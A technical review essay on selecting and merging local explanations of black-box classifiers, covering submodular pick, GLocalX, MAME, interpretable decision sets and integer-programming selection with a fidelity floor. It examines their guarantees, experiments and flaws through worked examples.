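In the simulation, classifiers had to label book and DVD reviews as positive or negative. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial features to the reviews. Each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other in the training and validation data, but in 10% of both classes in the test data. A classifier that relied on these features would therefore do well in validation and badly in the test. They trained pairs of random forests, with 30 trees each, until they found a pair with validation accuracies within 0.1% of each other but test accuracies at least 5% apart.

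A simulated user then looked at k explanations and distrusted every artificial feature that appeared in them. The user chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on distrusted features. Over 800 runs, LIME with submodular pick identified the better forest more often than any other combination of explainer and picking method. Its lead over LIME with random picking was largest when the user saw only a few explanations.

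This task favours methods that show as many important features as possible, because the simulated user can only distrust an artificial feature after seeing it. We can't infer from the result whether the chosen explanations describe the forests well in other respects.

For the first study with people, Ribeiro and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to choose between two classifiers that separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. The researchers had trained one on the original newsgroup posts and the other on a version without many of the misleading words.

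| Training data | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on religion websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who relied on the newsgroup accuracy would choose the wrong classifier. Accuracy on the websites, 819 for each class, was a better indication of real-world performance. In each setting, 100 workers saw explanations for six documents, with six words per explanation. Most chose the better classifier with either method of picking documents, but considerably more did so with submodular pick than with random picking. This was true both for LIME and for a simpler explainer that removes the most influential words until the prediction changes.

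In the second study, workers tried to improve the worse classifier by deleting words that seemed irrelevant to religion. Each saw ten explanations of ten words. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier separately for each of the first ten workers, then showed each new version to five more people. A third round, run the same way, produced 250 classifiers. Each sequence of three workers removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick and 157 with random picking. The three workers could see at most 300 different words between them, and random picking probably repeated more words.

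Removing more words is not an improvement in itself, but the classifiers from the submodular-pick paths also did better on the religion websites. The deletions weren't arbitrary either, since 174 of the 200 words were selected by at least half of the workers, and 68 by all of them. Each path took just under 11 minutes of a person's time.

These are good results for a method that needs almost no computation once the explanations exist. But they come from older kinds of classifier, and they show only that submodular pick is better than chance. They don't show how much the choice of objective matters, or whether another sensible selection method would have done as well.

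### Is the importance score any good?

Van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, also noted that submodular pick had been compared only with random picking and that nobody had evaluated its importance score separately. They identified two doubtful assumptions in the score. The first is that weights from different explanations are comparable, although their size depends on how many words an explanation contains and on the prediction being explained. The second is that a word matters more if it occurs more often, which favours words such as "the".

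They proposed two alternatives. The average score divides a word's total weight by the number of explanations that use it. The homogeneity-weighted score starts from the square-root score and reduces it for words whose importance is spread over several classes. To measure this spread, it uses the Shannon entropy H, which is zero when all of a word's importance belongs to one class and highest when the classes have equal shares:

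homogeneity-weighted score = (1 − (Hⱼ − H_min) / (H_max − H_min)) × Iⱼ

H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropies of any word. The scores can rank the same words quite differently. In an invented example with three words, "the" has its weight split evenly between two classes, while each of the other two words belongs to only one class.

| Word | Explanations using it | Weight in each | Square-root score | Average score | Homogeneity-weighted score |
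|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 100 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.01 | 0 |
| excellent | 4 | 0.16 | 0.8 | 0.16 | 0.8 |
| lavender | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

The square-root score ranks the function word first, and the average score ranks the rarest word first. Only the homogeneity-weighted score ranks "excellent" first.

Van der Linden and colleagues tested the three scores on two neural networks, one that classified 3,000 short review sentences by sentiment and one that sorted about 20,000 newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They removed words from each document in the order of their global ranking and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. If a ranking is good, the first removals should lower that probability the most. With the square-root score, the first removals lowered it no more than removing words at random did, and the overall result was only slightly better than random.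 The average and homogeneity-weighted scores both did clearly better, with the average score slightly ahead on sentiment and the homogeneity-weighted score ahead on the newsgroups.

A later test gave almost the opposite order. Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld (2023), in *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations*, applied the scores to anchors instead of LIME weights, so each word's total was the number of times it served as an anchor. Their main black-box model was DeBERTa, a language model they trained to classify tweets and Amazon reviews. In their removal test, the square-root score did about as well as the best method, and the average score did worst.

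The two tests remove words differently, which probably explains much of the disagreement. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the same number of words from every document, starting with its highest-ranked words. Ranking a rare word first made no difference to documents that didn't contain it, because they lost their next-ranked word instead. Mor and colleagues removed only the 20 top-ranked words for a class and left documents without any of those words unchanged, so a list of rare words had little effect on the average document. Their test better matches the purpose of submodular pick's importance score, which should be high for words that affect many inputs.

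The word lists themselves show that both scores have weaknesses. For one class of reviews of home and kitchen products, the top ten under the square-root score included "great", "love" and "perfect" but also "and", "my" and "I". The average score produced "castle", "wars", "kumar" and "lavender". Mor and colleagues proposed a score that allows for some anchors being mistakes. With their settings, it ranks words by

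2 × (the word's share of all anchors) − (the word's share of all non-anchors)

Function words make up a large share of the non-anchors, so they drop down the list. The top ten for the same reviews became "great", "love", "best", "excellent" and similar words. Mor and colleagues consider these lists more useful than those from the square-root score, but accept that their removal test doesn't capture the difference.

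A poor importance score probably harms submodular pick less than these rankings suggest, because each word counts only once. If "the" appears in most explanations, almost any first choice will include it, and its inflated score then has no effect on the remaining choices. Overrated words that rarely appear together would do more harm, since each could take up a separate place in the selection. Both teams tested rankings of words, but neither tested how different scores would change the explanations that submodular pick chooses. For text, the simplest precaution is to delete the columns for function words before selecting explanations.

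### The explanations cost more than the selection

Choosing ten explanations from 10,000 requires about 100,000 coverage calculations, which a computer can do quickly. Producing the 10,000 explanations takes far longer. When Mor and colleagues ran the published Anchor code on a collection of that size, it took almost two days, and still more than an hour after they optimised it.

Mor and colleagues then made the computation up to 30 times faster by accepting less precise explanations. The Anchor algorithm tests a word by replacing other words in the document, with a language model suggesting up to 500 candidates for each gap. They reduced this to 50, which didn't worsen the results and sometimes improved them. They also required less statistical confidence for each anchor, ignored function words and words with fewer than five occurrences, and stopped working on words that could no longer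 reach the top 20. The fast version's top 20 generally shared about 80% of its words with the original list.

Some of these savings should carry over to submodular pick, which also combines many noisy explanations and so may not need each one to be precise. But dropping words that cannot reach the top 20 would not be safe, because a selection can gain feature coverage from words much further down the list.

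### Submodular pick for time series

Submodular pick requires features that mean the same thing in every explanation. Words meet this requirement, but LIME's features for images are patches, and a patch of one photograph has no obvious counterpart in another. Ribeiro and colleagues left open how to choose images. Time series such as heartbeat recordings raise the same difficulty, because a peak may come slightly earlier in one recording than in the next.

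*L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) solves this by clustering similar events (rises, falls, peaks and troughs) from different time series and treating each cluster as submodular pick treats a word. Its local explainer, LOMATCE, alters segments of a series and fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs, using these events as features. L2GTX chooses series with the same square-root score and greedy loop, then averages the timing, duration or height of their events, so the reader gets a summary for each class instead of k separate explanations. On measurements of coffee beans, for example, the summaries for two neural networks both emphasised positions 210 to 240, where high peaks indicated Robusta.

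The greedy guarantee carries over because the objective is still weighted coverage. L2GTX handles signs differently, though. It uses absolute values for the importance score, but a series covers a cluster only if its entry is positive. If the entries keep the signs of LOMATCE's linear model, an event that counts against the predicted class makes its cluster more important without covering it. This may be deliberate, since Mekonnen's *Explaining Time Series Classifiers Through Post-Hoc XAI Methods Capturing Temporal Dependencies* had already described the aim as covering clusters with positive scores.

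The budget is a bigger concern. Mekonnen and colleagues sample 15 or 30 series from each class and set the budget equal to that number.

| Datasets | Classes | Sampled per class | Pool | Budget | Share of pool kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECG200, GunPoint, Coffee | 2 | 15 | 30 | 15 | one half |
| FordA, FordB | 2 | 30 | 60 | 30 | one half |
| CBF | 3 | 30 | 90 | 30 | one third |

L2GTX's pseudocode makes a single selection from the whole pool, which leaves little to select. If four series in a pool of 30 contain a cluster, a random half of the pool misses it only about 5% of the time. If the selection ran separately for each class, the budget would equal the pool size and the method would keep everything. A large budget gives the reader less extra work than in SP-LIME, because the reader sees only averages. But there is also less reason to select at all, since L2GTX has already computed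 explanations for the entire pool and could average over all of them.

The experiments don't show whether the selection helps. Mekonnen and colleagues report a "global faithfulness" between 0.50 and 0.83, depending on the dataset and classifier, and find that it hardly changes when they merge the clusters more aggressively. They conclude that merging preserves faithfulness. But their measure is the average R² of the chosen series' own local models, which LOMATCE fits before any merging. Merging can affect this average only by changing which series the method selects, and because the method selects a third or half of the pool every time, the average can't change much. They did not compare the selected series with randomly chosen ones, which would have tested the selection directly.

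## GLocalX and other methods that merge explanations instead of selecting them

Submodular pick and L2GTX can only choose among explanations already in the candidate pool, which limits them when all of those explanations are narrow. Suppose a black-box model denies loans to all unemployed applicants aged 20 to 40, and the pool holds one rule for those aged 20 to 30 and another for those aged 25 to 40. A single rule could describe the whole group, but selection can't return it unless a local explainer produced it. Merging can create that rule by combining the two narrower ones.

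### How GLocalX merges rules

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, start from local rules that LORE produces, one for each input in a dataset. Each rule begins as a "theory", meaning a set of rules that so far has only one member. GLocalX then repeats four steps:

1. Compute the similarity of every two theories, which is the number of inputs that both cover divided by the number that at least one covers (the Jaccard similarity).
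2. Draw a random batch of inputs, 128 in the experiments.
3. Take the most similar pair of theories and go through the batch. Where rules from the two theories cover the same input, join them if they predict the same outcome, and cut one of them back if they don't.
4. Compare the merged theory with the original pair by the Bayesian Information Criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. If the merged theory scores at least as well, it replaces the pair. Otherwise, try the next most similar pair.

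The process stops when only one theory is left or when no pair passes the test. A final filter keeps the rules with the highest fidelity, for example the top 5%. If several of the remaining rules cover an input, the most accurate one determines the prediction. Inputs that no rule covers get the majority outcome.

For the BIC, Setzu and colleagues measure fit by the rules' fidelity and complexity by the average number of conditions per rule. A merge can therefore lower fidelity and still pass the test if it shortens the rules enough.

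### One merge of two loan rules

Suppose rule A denies a loan if the applicant is aged 20 to 30, has no job and asks for more than 8,000, while rule B denies it if the applicant is aged 25 to 40 and has no job. GLocalX merges them, feature by feature, into a rule that denies applicants aged 20 to 40 with no job. Where both rules restrict a feature, the merged rule covers both ranges. The condition on the loan amount is dropped because only rule A has it.

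| Applicant | Age | Job | Amount | Black-box model | Rule A | Rule B | Joined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 | no | 10,000 | deny | covers | – | covers |
| 2 | 26 | no | 9,000 | deny | covers | covers | covers |
| 3 | 28 | no | 12,000 | deny | covers | covers | covers |
| 4 | 29 | no | 4,000 | deny | – | covers | covers |
| 5 | 38 | no | 6,000 | deny | – | covers | covers |
| 6 | 22 | no | 3,000 | grant | – | – | covers |
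| 7 | 45 | yes | 5,000 | grant | – | – | – |
| 8 | 33 | yes | 9,000 | grant | – | – | – |

Rules A and B together cover five applicants and share two of them, so their similarity is 0.4. The joined rule has two conditions, while the old rules averaged 2.5. But it also covers applicant 6, whom neither old rule covered, and misclassifies that applicant. The BIC balances this error against the shorter rule. If the batch doesn't include applicant 6, the joined rule makes no errors on it and the merge is certain to pass.

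A join can also fill gaps between rules. In *GLocalX and the Local to Global explanation paradigm*, Setzu joins the age ranges 15 to 20 and 25 to 40 into 15 to 40, which adds people in their early twenties whom neither rule covered.

Now suppose the joined rule, which denies loans, conflicts with one that grants loans to applicants aged 35 to 60 who ask for at most 10,000. Applicant 5 satisfies both. GLocalX keeps the rule with the higher fidelity unchanged and narrows the other. If the rule that denies loans has the higher fidelity, the rule that grants them shrinks to ages 40 to 60. This removes the conflict, but no rule now covers a 37-year-old with a job who asks for 5,000, even though the rule that denies loans never applied to that person.

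### What the experiments found

Setzu and colleagues tested GLocalX on three public datasets (Adult for incomes, COMPAS for reoffending and German for credit) and on Diva, a private dataset from the Italian Ministry of Economics about tax fraud. They explained neural networks, random forests and support vector machines on Adult and COMPAS, and only random forests on the other two, which makes eight black-box models in all. The competitors were CPAR, an older rule learner, and decision trees, all of which learned from the black-box model's outputs. A further baseline simply kept every local rule. Setzu's slides give the averages over the eight models:

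| Method | Fidelity | Rules | Conditions per rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLocalX | 85.1% | 8.5 | 4.3 |
| GLocalX without the original data | 83.5% | 9.5 | 4.8 |
| CPAR | 86.6% | 91.6 | 3.1 |
| Full decision tree | 87.5% | 1,036.5 | 6.6 |
| Pruned decision tree | 85.5% | 29.1 | 2.6 |
| All local rules | 76.8% | 2,660 | 4.1 |

GLocalX nearly matches the pruned tree's fidelity with less than a third as many rules. Its rules are longer, but they contain only about 36 conditions in total, compared with about 77 for the tree. GLocalX loses more fidelity on some models. For the neural network on COMPAS, its three rules reached 75.9% fidelity, while CPAR reached 82.1% with 69 rules.

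Fidelity changed little when Setzu and colleagues gave GLocalX random samples of 1% to 80% of the local rules. The main effect of adding rules was a longer final list.

The runs without the original data still needed inputs for testing the merges, so Setzu and colleagues estimated the joint distribution of the features and drew artificial records from it. Fidelity fell by at most about three percentage points. Someone who knew nothing about how the features are distributed could not do this, and could make only the merges that logic alone can justify.

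The comparison with all local rules makes merging look very effective, but GLocalX also filters its rules and that baseline does not. The filter has a large effect of its own. With a cut-off at the 75th percentile of fidelity, GLocalX kept 31 rules on average and reached 83.0%, while at the 90th percentile it kept 11.5 rules and reached 84.7%. Setzu and colleagues did not apply the same filter to the unmerged rules or select greedily from them, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from merging. (Seppäläinen and colleagues later reported that their greedy selection was competitive with other aggregation methods.)

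An example from COMPAS shows that merging can leave redundant rules. GLocalX reduced 1,515 local rules for a random forest to six, with 86% fidelity. One of the six applies to men under 45 with at least four prior offences. Another makes the same prediction but also requires the current charge to be light, so it adds no coverage. A third rule, about short prison time, makes two of the remaining rules redundant in the same way. In greedy selection for rule coverage, the three narrower rules would have counted for nothing once the two broader ones were selected.

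### A check on every merge is not a guarantee

Checking each merge does not guarantee "high fidelity and low complexity" in the final explanation, although Setzu and colleagues write that it does. The test compares a merged theory only with the pair it replaces, and it allows some loss of fidelity in exchange for shorter rules. It doesn't limit the total loss, so 50 merges in a row could each lower fidelity by half a percentage point and still pass.

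The batches add another source of error, as applicant 6 shows. Setzu and colleagues attribute the lower fidelity of the longer rule lists to the batches, since a poor rule that does well on one batch can get into the final set. A later step may cut such a rule back, but GLocalX never undoes the merge that created it. It also stops as soon as no single merge improves the criterion, even if two merges together would.

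A stricter test for merges would not give GLocalX a guarantee as strong as the one for greedy selection. If GLocalX accepted a merge only when it improved the whole set of rules on all the data, the final rules would score at least as well as the local rules it started from, which averaged 76.8% fidelity. The proof for greedy selection shows that, at each step, some candidate closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best possible selection. Nobody has shown that a merge of comparable value is always available.

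A method can build new rules and still keep part of the guarantee. *CFIRE* collects the sets of features that local explanations often mark as important together. For each set, it draws the smallest box around the inputs whose explanations contain those features, and uses a decision tree to split any box that contains too many inputs from other classes. Greedy set cover then picks the final boxes. The logarithmic bound for set cover applies to this last step, but only relative to the best cover these boxes allow. Finding the smallest set of boxes of any kind that fits the predictions is NP-hard, and even deciding whether two boxes are enough for a class is NP-complete.

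CFIRE's boxes end at the outermost inputs they were drawn around, so they extrapolate less than GLocalX's joins. CFIRE had a higher average F1 score than an equally long list of anchors on 13 of 14 datasets, with 50 neural networks for each dataset. F1 combines precision with the share of inputs that the rules classify correctly. When there was no limit on the number of anchors, they did better than CFIRE on eight datasets but needed up to three times as many rules.

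### When overlapping rules disagree

The six COMPAS rules also contradict each other. A 30-year-old man with five prior offences and little time in prison satisfies rules for both outcomes. Plain coverage objectives don't penalize such conflicts, since a data point counts as covered whether or not its rules agree. Proxy loss doesn't either, because it scores each point by whichever chosen explainer fits best.

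When rules conflict, GLocalX and CFIRE both use the most accurate one. This always produces a prediction, but a reader cannot rely on a rule without checking whether a more accurate one overrides it. Linear explanations have a similar problem. Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, criticise Ribeiro and colleagues' collections of local models for not specifying which model applies to which part of the data.

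Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec (2016), in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, made overlap part of the objective. They learn rules from labelled data, not from a black-box model, but they also choose them from a large pool of candidates. Their objective adds up seven scores, which favour few rules, short rules, few errors, wide correct coverage, at least one rule for each class, and little overlap. Overlap accounts for two of the seven, one for rules that agree and one for rules that disagree, so that a user can weight them differently. Each has the form

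N × M² − Σ overlap(r, r′)

where N is the number of data points, M is the number of candidate conditions, and the sum adds up the points that each pair of chosen rules has in common. The constant N × M² keeps the score from becoming negative.

The objective is still submodular, because a new rule's penalty depends on its overlap with the rules already chosen and can only grow as more rules are chosen. But it is no longer monotone, because adding a rule can lower the score. The first step of the greedy proof relies on monotonicity, since it adds the best k explainers to the current selection on the assumption that this does not lower the score.

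When overlaps are penalized, greedy selection can't guarantee any fixed share of the best score. Suppose ten rules cover ten separate points each, and an eleventh covers 11 points, at least one from each of the ten. Let the score be the number of covered points minus ten for every overlap. Greedy selection starts with the eleventh rule. Any other rule would then add at most nine points and incur a penalty of at least ten, so it stops with a score of 11, while the ten separate rules would score 100. With 100 separate rules of 100 points each, an overlapping rule of 101 points and a penalty of 100, greedy selection scores 101 against a possible 10,000, and its share keeps shrinking as the example grows.

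Lakkaraju and colleagues instead use smooth local search, a randomised method that can remove rules as well as add them. On average, it reaches at least about two fifths of the best possible score. However, the score includes the constants, which add 10 × 100 × 11² = 121,000 in the example with 11 rules and 100 points. The best selection there scores 121,100, so an empty selection, which scores 121,000, easily satisfies the guarantee.

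This also happens with realistic settings. *Learning High Coverage Discriminative Parsimonious Rulesets* (Antony, Sankaran and colleagues, 2026) ran interpretable decision sets with weights between 1 and 500 on pools of at least 160 rules. In that range, the empty set always scores at least 99% of the maximum. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) adds a large constant for the same reason. So does MUSE, which Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed in 2019 for explaining black-box models. MUSE's approximation guarantee is roughly one fifth.

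The penalty may still be useful in practice. On the records of about 150,000 patients, interpretable decision sets used 12 rules and left 13% of patients uncovered. Two rules overlapped by 9% on average, compared with 12% for the 38 rules of CN2, an older method. But rules that cover little can easily have low overlap. Lakkaraju and colleagues had tuned their weights to leave at most 15% uncovered, whereas Antony and colleagues found that decision sets covered only 35% of the data on average over 12 datasets, and 6% on Adult.

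Antony and colleagues replace the penalty with a hard limit on overlap. Their algorithm picks the rule with the highest coverage, discards every candidate that has too large a share of its points inside that rule, and repeats. It covered 97% of the data on average with seven rules. With an overlap limit of 50% and ten rules, their proof guarantees at most 40% of the best coverage, and the guarantee weakens as the candidates overlap more.

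They also propose a faster algorithm that subtracts the mean overlap, and state that it reaches a quarter of the best score. The proof assumes a submodular objective, but this one isn't submodular, because the mean divides the total overlap by the square of the number of rules. Adding a rule that overlaps with nothing leaves a single rule's penalty at zero but cuts the penalty of two overlapping rules by more than half, so the new rule adds more to the score of the larger selection. *Diverse Rule Sets* (2020) avoids penalties by rewarding differences between rules, and a greedy algorithm then reaches at least half of the best score.

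### Fusing linear explanations with a penalty

GLocalX decides about one merge at a time. Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues (2020), in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, instead compute all the explanations together and gradually force them to agree. Their method, MAME, works with linear explanations like those of LIME. If θᵢ is the list of weights that explains input i, MAME minimises

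Σᵢ (local error of θᵢ + αᵢ × sum of the absolute weights in θᵢ) + β × Σ wᵢⱼ × ‖θᵢ − θⱼ‖

The local error is the same weighted sum of squares as in LIME, and the αᵢ term keeps each explanation short. The last term penalises differences between the explanations of inputs i and j. Users can set wᵢⱼ high for pairs of inputs they expect to have the same explanation.

When β is zero, every input has its own explanation. As β rises, the explanations move towards each other and fuse. Suppose two inputs have one weight each, and their local errors are (θ₁ − 2)² and (θ₂ − 4)². With a penalty of β × |θ₁ − θ₂|, the best weights are 2 + β/2 and 4 − β/2 until they meet at 3, when β reaches 2. For any larger β, the two inputs share an explanation. Recording these fusions produces a tree with the local explanations at the bottom and a single global one at the top, and a reader can choose any level in between.

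This problem is convex, so an algorithm can't get stuck in a false optimum, and the NP-hardness of choosing a subset doesn't apply. But MAME is solving a different problem from subset selection, and the level of its tree with four groups need not contain the four explanations with the highest fidelity. Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues prove that a shortcut in the computation, which updates the weights only once for each value of β, gives results that approach the exact solutions as the steps in β get smaller. Their theorem doesn't cover how well those solutions imitate the black-box model.

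Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues tested fidelity experimentally by giving each test input the explanation of its nearest neighbour and measuring R². For neural networks on four classification datasets, MAME did better than SP-LIME when the number of explanations was small. It also did better than a two-step method that clusters finished LIME explanations without checking them against the black-box model. On the fifth dataset, about cars' fuel consumption, MAME and the two-step method did about equally well, and both beat SP-LIME.

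They also asked 30 data scientists to predict how a random forest would assess loan applicants. Ten people used each method, and each person saw four explanations. The MAME group's predictions were closest to the forest's outputs. That group also matched applicants to the right explanation in about seven of ten trials, compared with fewer than three in ten for the other groups. The matching task suited SP-LIME badly because it chooses inputs that show important features and doesn't divide the data into groups.

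### Rules from the explanations of graph nodes

Cavalcante and Rocha's method for citation networks, published in August 2026, merges explanations by training an ordinary decision tree on the sufficient sets of words that explain each document.

The sufficient sets take little computation because the model's scores are sums. Each word adds to or subtracts from the predicted class's lead over a rival. To test whether a set of words is sufficient, Cavalcante and Rocha assume the worst case, in which every helpful word outside the set disappears and every harmful one stays. If the predicted class still doesn't fall behind any rival, the set is sufficient. They start with all the words and try to remove them one at a time. Suppose there is one rival and the words contribute +4, +2, +2 and −3. Removing the first word leaves a lead of 2 + 2 − 3 = 1, so it can be removed, but then both of the +2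 words have to stay. The result is a set of two words from which nothing more can be removed, although the +4 word would have been enough by itself.

The tree allows at most 12 successive splits, and each path through it becomes a rule. The comparison is with LogicXGNN, another method that extracts rules from graph networks:

| Dataset | Fidelity | Rules | LogicXGNN's fidelity | LogicXGNN's rules |
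|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAShapes (artificial) | 100% | 6 | 100% | 4 |
| Cora | 90.7% | 77 | 78.6% | 318 |
| Citeseer | 83.5% | 72 | 76.6% | 445 |
| PubMed | 99.9% | 31 | 69.7% | 153 |

On Cora, explanations contain an average of 67 word-document pairs, while rules have an average of only eight conditions. The ten broadest rules apply to 80% of the documents. But Cavalcante and Rocha acknowledge that the explanations' guarantee of sufficiency is lost when they are turned into rules.

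The fidelity figures are also easy to misread, because the tree's inputs already depend on the model's prediction. A rule's conditions test whether a word belongs to a document's sufficient set, not whether it occurs near the document, and computing that set requires the prediction. To find out which rule applies to a new document, someone would first have to run the model and explain its prediction.

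## Integer programming: computing the best subset exactly

GLocalX can build rules that are missing from the candidate pool, but nobody can tell how far its final rules are from the best possible ones. Li and colleagues instead choose only from the explainers already in the pool and look for the exact best subset. They use integer programming, a standard technique for optimisation problems whose unknowns must be whole numbers. Their paper appeared at the AAAI conference in 2022, two years after the first preprint. A later version is a chapter of Li's (2024) doctoral dissertation, *Interpretable and Personalized Decision-Making in Healthcare*.

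### Coverage with a floor on fidelity

Each candidate explainer is centred on a data point and has a radius. The data points within that radius form its ball, and the explainer is meant only for those points. The user sets the radii, the budget k and a fidelity floor φ in advance. Li and colleagues then look for a set of at most k explainers whose balls together contain the most data points. Each chosen explainer must agree with the black-box model on at least a fraction φ of the points in its ball.

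### Writing the problem as linear constraints

The integer program has three kinds of variable, and each variable can only be 0 or 1:

- wᵢ is 1 if the selection includes explainer i.
- zᵢⱼ is 1 if explainer i covers data point j.
- yⱼ is 1 if at least one chosen explainer covers data point j.

We maximise the sum of all the yⱼ, which is the number of covered points. The constraints below make the variables behave as described. In them, dᵢⱼ is the distance from the centre of explainer i to point j, and rᵢ is the explainer's radius. mᵢⱼ is 1 if explainer i gives point j the same label as the black-box model does, and 0 otherwise.

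| Constraint | Meaning |
|---|---|
| zᵢⱼ ≤ wᵢ | Only a chosen explainer can cover points |
| dᵢⱼ × zᵢⱼ ≤ rᵢ | An explainer can cover only points within its radius |
| zᵢⱼ ≤ yⱼ | A point counts if any explainer covers it |
| yⱼ ≤ Σᵢ zᵢⱼ | A point counts only if some explainer covers it |
| Σⱼ (mᵢⱼ − φ) × zᵢⱼ ≥ 0 | Each explainer meets the fidelity floor |
| Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ k | The selection stays within the budget |

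The left side of the distance constraint is zero whenever zᵢⱼ is 0, so the constraint restricts only the points that an explainer covers. The fidelity constraint sums a score over the covered points. If φ is 0.9, each covered point adds 0.1 if the explainer agrees with the black-box model there and subtracts 0.9 if it disagrees. Nine agreements therefore offset one disagreement, which corresponds to 90% fidelity.

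The program is linear because no constraint multiplies one variable by another. It stays linear however complicated the black-box model is, because the user computes every mᵢⱼ before the optimisation starts. With 779 data points and one explainer for each, the program has 608,399 variables and about 1.8 million constraints, nearly all of which come from having a zᵢⱼ for every pair of data point and explainer.

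### How a solver proves that a selection is the best

An integer-programming solver first drops the requirement that the variables be whole numbers. It can then keep half of an explainer, for instance, which uses half a place in the budget and half-covers each point in its ball. This relaxed problem is a linear program, which computers can solve efficiently. It still allows every whole-number selection, so its best value is an upper bound on the best value those selections can reach.

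In a small invented example, the data points are the four corners of a regular tetrahedron (a pyramid with four equal triangular faces) and the midpoints of its six edges. Only the explainers at the corners, A, B, C and D, meet the fidelity floor. Each explainer's ball contains its corner and the midpoints of the three edges that meet there. With a budget of two, greedy selection picks one of these explainers, which covers four points, and then another, which adds three because the two balls share a midpoint. Together they cover seven of the ten points.

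In the relaxed problem, keeping half of every explainer gives a better answer. Each midpoint lies in two balls, so two halves cover it fully, while each corner is only half covered. The value is 6 + 4 × ½ = 8, so a selection that covers eight points might still exist.

To find out, the solver branches. It splits all selections into those that contain A and those that don't, and solves the relaxed problem again for each group.

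| Selections considered | Upper bound on covered points | Best selection found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8 | 7 |
| Those with A | 7 | 7 |
| Those without A | 7 | 7 |

Every selection belongs to one of the two groups, and no selection in either group covers more than seven points. The greedy selection is therefore optimal. If one group had a bound of eight, the solver would have divided it again, separating the selections that contain B from those that don't. A bound of 7.6 would have been low enough to stop, because the number of covered points is a whole number.

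This method is called branch and bound. It saves little here, since there are only six pairs to check, but in a large problem a single bound can rule out billions of subsets at once. Solvers also add constraints, called cuts, that exclude fractional answers but no actual selection, which lowers the bound faster.

A solver is useful even if the user stops it early. Suppose it has found a selection that covers 400 points and has proved that no selection covers more than 420. The selection then reaches at least 95% of the best possible coverage. This bound applies only to that pool, but it can be far higher than the 63% that greedy selection guarantees for every pool.

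Li writes that commercial solvers can solve the program efficiently. This may be true for the datasets in the experiments, but it can't be guaranteed in general, because the problem is NP-hard and the number of branches can grow exponentially in the worst case.

Like the greedy guarantee, a proof of optimality applies only to the given pool and data. But if a proven optimum covers only 45% of the data, the user knows that a longer search won't raise coverage and that the pool, the budget or the floor has to change.

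### Were earlier methods only heuristics?

The abstract of the AAAI paper says that existing methods use only heuristics to combine local explainers. Li adds that all of them therefore lack theoretical performance guarantees. Li's claim is wrong about submodular pick, which Li discusses and uses as a baseline. Submodular pick may miss the best subset, but it has the 1 − 1/e guarantee for feature coverage.

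A narrower claim would be correct, because that guarantee doesn't extend to radius coverage or fidelity, the quantities that Li and colleagues want to control, and GLocalX has no guarantee for either. Interpretable decision sets, another of the baselines, do come with a guarantee, though a nearly empty one. (They also learn rules directly instead of combining local explainers, so the claim may not have been meant to include them.)

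Li also describes the problem as "conjectured" to be intractable. For maximum coverage in general this is no conjecture, since NP-hardness is a theorem.

### Filtering first makes greedy selection safe

An exact solver isn't needed to get a guarantee for the problem that Li and colleagues state. Whether an explainer meets the floor depends on its own predictions, its own radius and the data. It doesn't depend on which other explainers are in the selection. The lowest fidelity in a set is at least φ exactly when every member has a fidelity of at least φ, so a much simpler method is available:

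1. For each candidate, compute the share of points in its ball where it agrees with the black-box model.
2. Discard every candidate whose share is below φ.
3. Choose greedily from the rest, each time taking the explainer that covers the most new points.

No valid selection could include a discarded candidate, and any k of the remaining candidates form a valid selection. The problem after the second step is therefore plain maximum coverage. The third step chooses only explainers that meet the floor, and by the standard greedy proof it reaches at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible coverage.

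Operations researchers call this remaining problem the maximal covering location problem. A typical version is to place k fire stations so that as many homes as possible are within a set distance of a station.

For 779 data points, the first step takes at most about 607,000 label comparisons. Choosing ten explainers then takes fewer than 8,000 coverage calculations. A user who wants a proof of optimality can still run a solver after the filter, on a program with at most 1,558 variables instead of 608,399. The program no longer needs the zᵢⱼ, because a constraint can directly require that a point counts only if the selection includes an explainer whose ball contains it.

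The filter also works if the user hasn't chosen the radii. Each combination of centre and radius can be a separate candidate in the pool, with its own explainer and fidelity. If the explainer doesn't depend on the radius, one candidate per centre is enough, the one with the largest radius that passes the floor, because it covers everything a smaller one does.

If the fidelity floor φ applied to the selection's average, low-fidelity explainers could not be discarded in advance. With φ at 0.9, for example, an explainer with 80% fidelity would be acceptable alongside one with 100%. The proof for the greedy algorithm would then no longer apply, but an integer program can handle the floor with one extra linear constraint. It can also handle other conditions on the selection as a whole, such as covering at least 30% of the patients with each subtype of a disease. Such conditions are a better reason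 to use integer programming than other methods' lack of a guarantee.

With or without a solver, the fidelity floor is less reliable when a ball contains few points. An explainer whose ball contains only its own centre has 100% fidelity if it gets that one point right. Even with ten independent points, an explainer that is right 75% of the time has a 24% chance of getting at least nine right and passing a floor of 0.9. In a pool of several hundred candidates, quite a few could pass by luck. Requiring a minimum number of points in each ball, or checking fidelity on fresh samples, would reduce the problem and leave the greedy guarantee intact.

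### A gap in the printed constraints

The constraints in the table limit which points an explainer may cover, but they don't require a chosen explainer to cover every point in its ball. The program checks fidelity only at points where zᵢⱼ is 1, and the solver can set zᵢⱼ to 0 wherever the explainer is wrong.

Suppose an explainer has ten points in its ball and agrees with the black-box model at six of them. Its fidelity is 60%, so a floor of 0.9 should exclude it. If all ten points enter the fidelity constraint, the sum is 6 × 0.1 − 4 × 0.9 = −3, which violates the constraint. But the solver is allowed to count only the six agreements. The sum is then 0.6, so the constraint holds and the explainer contributes six covered points.

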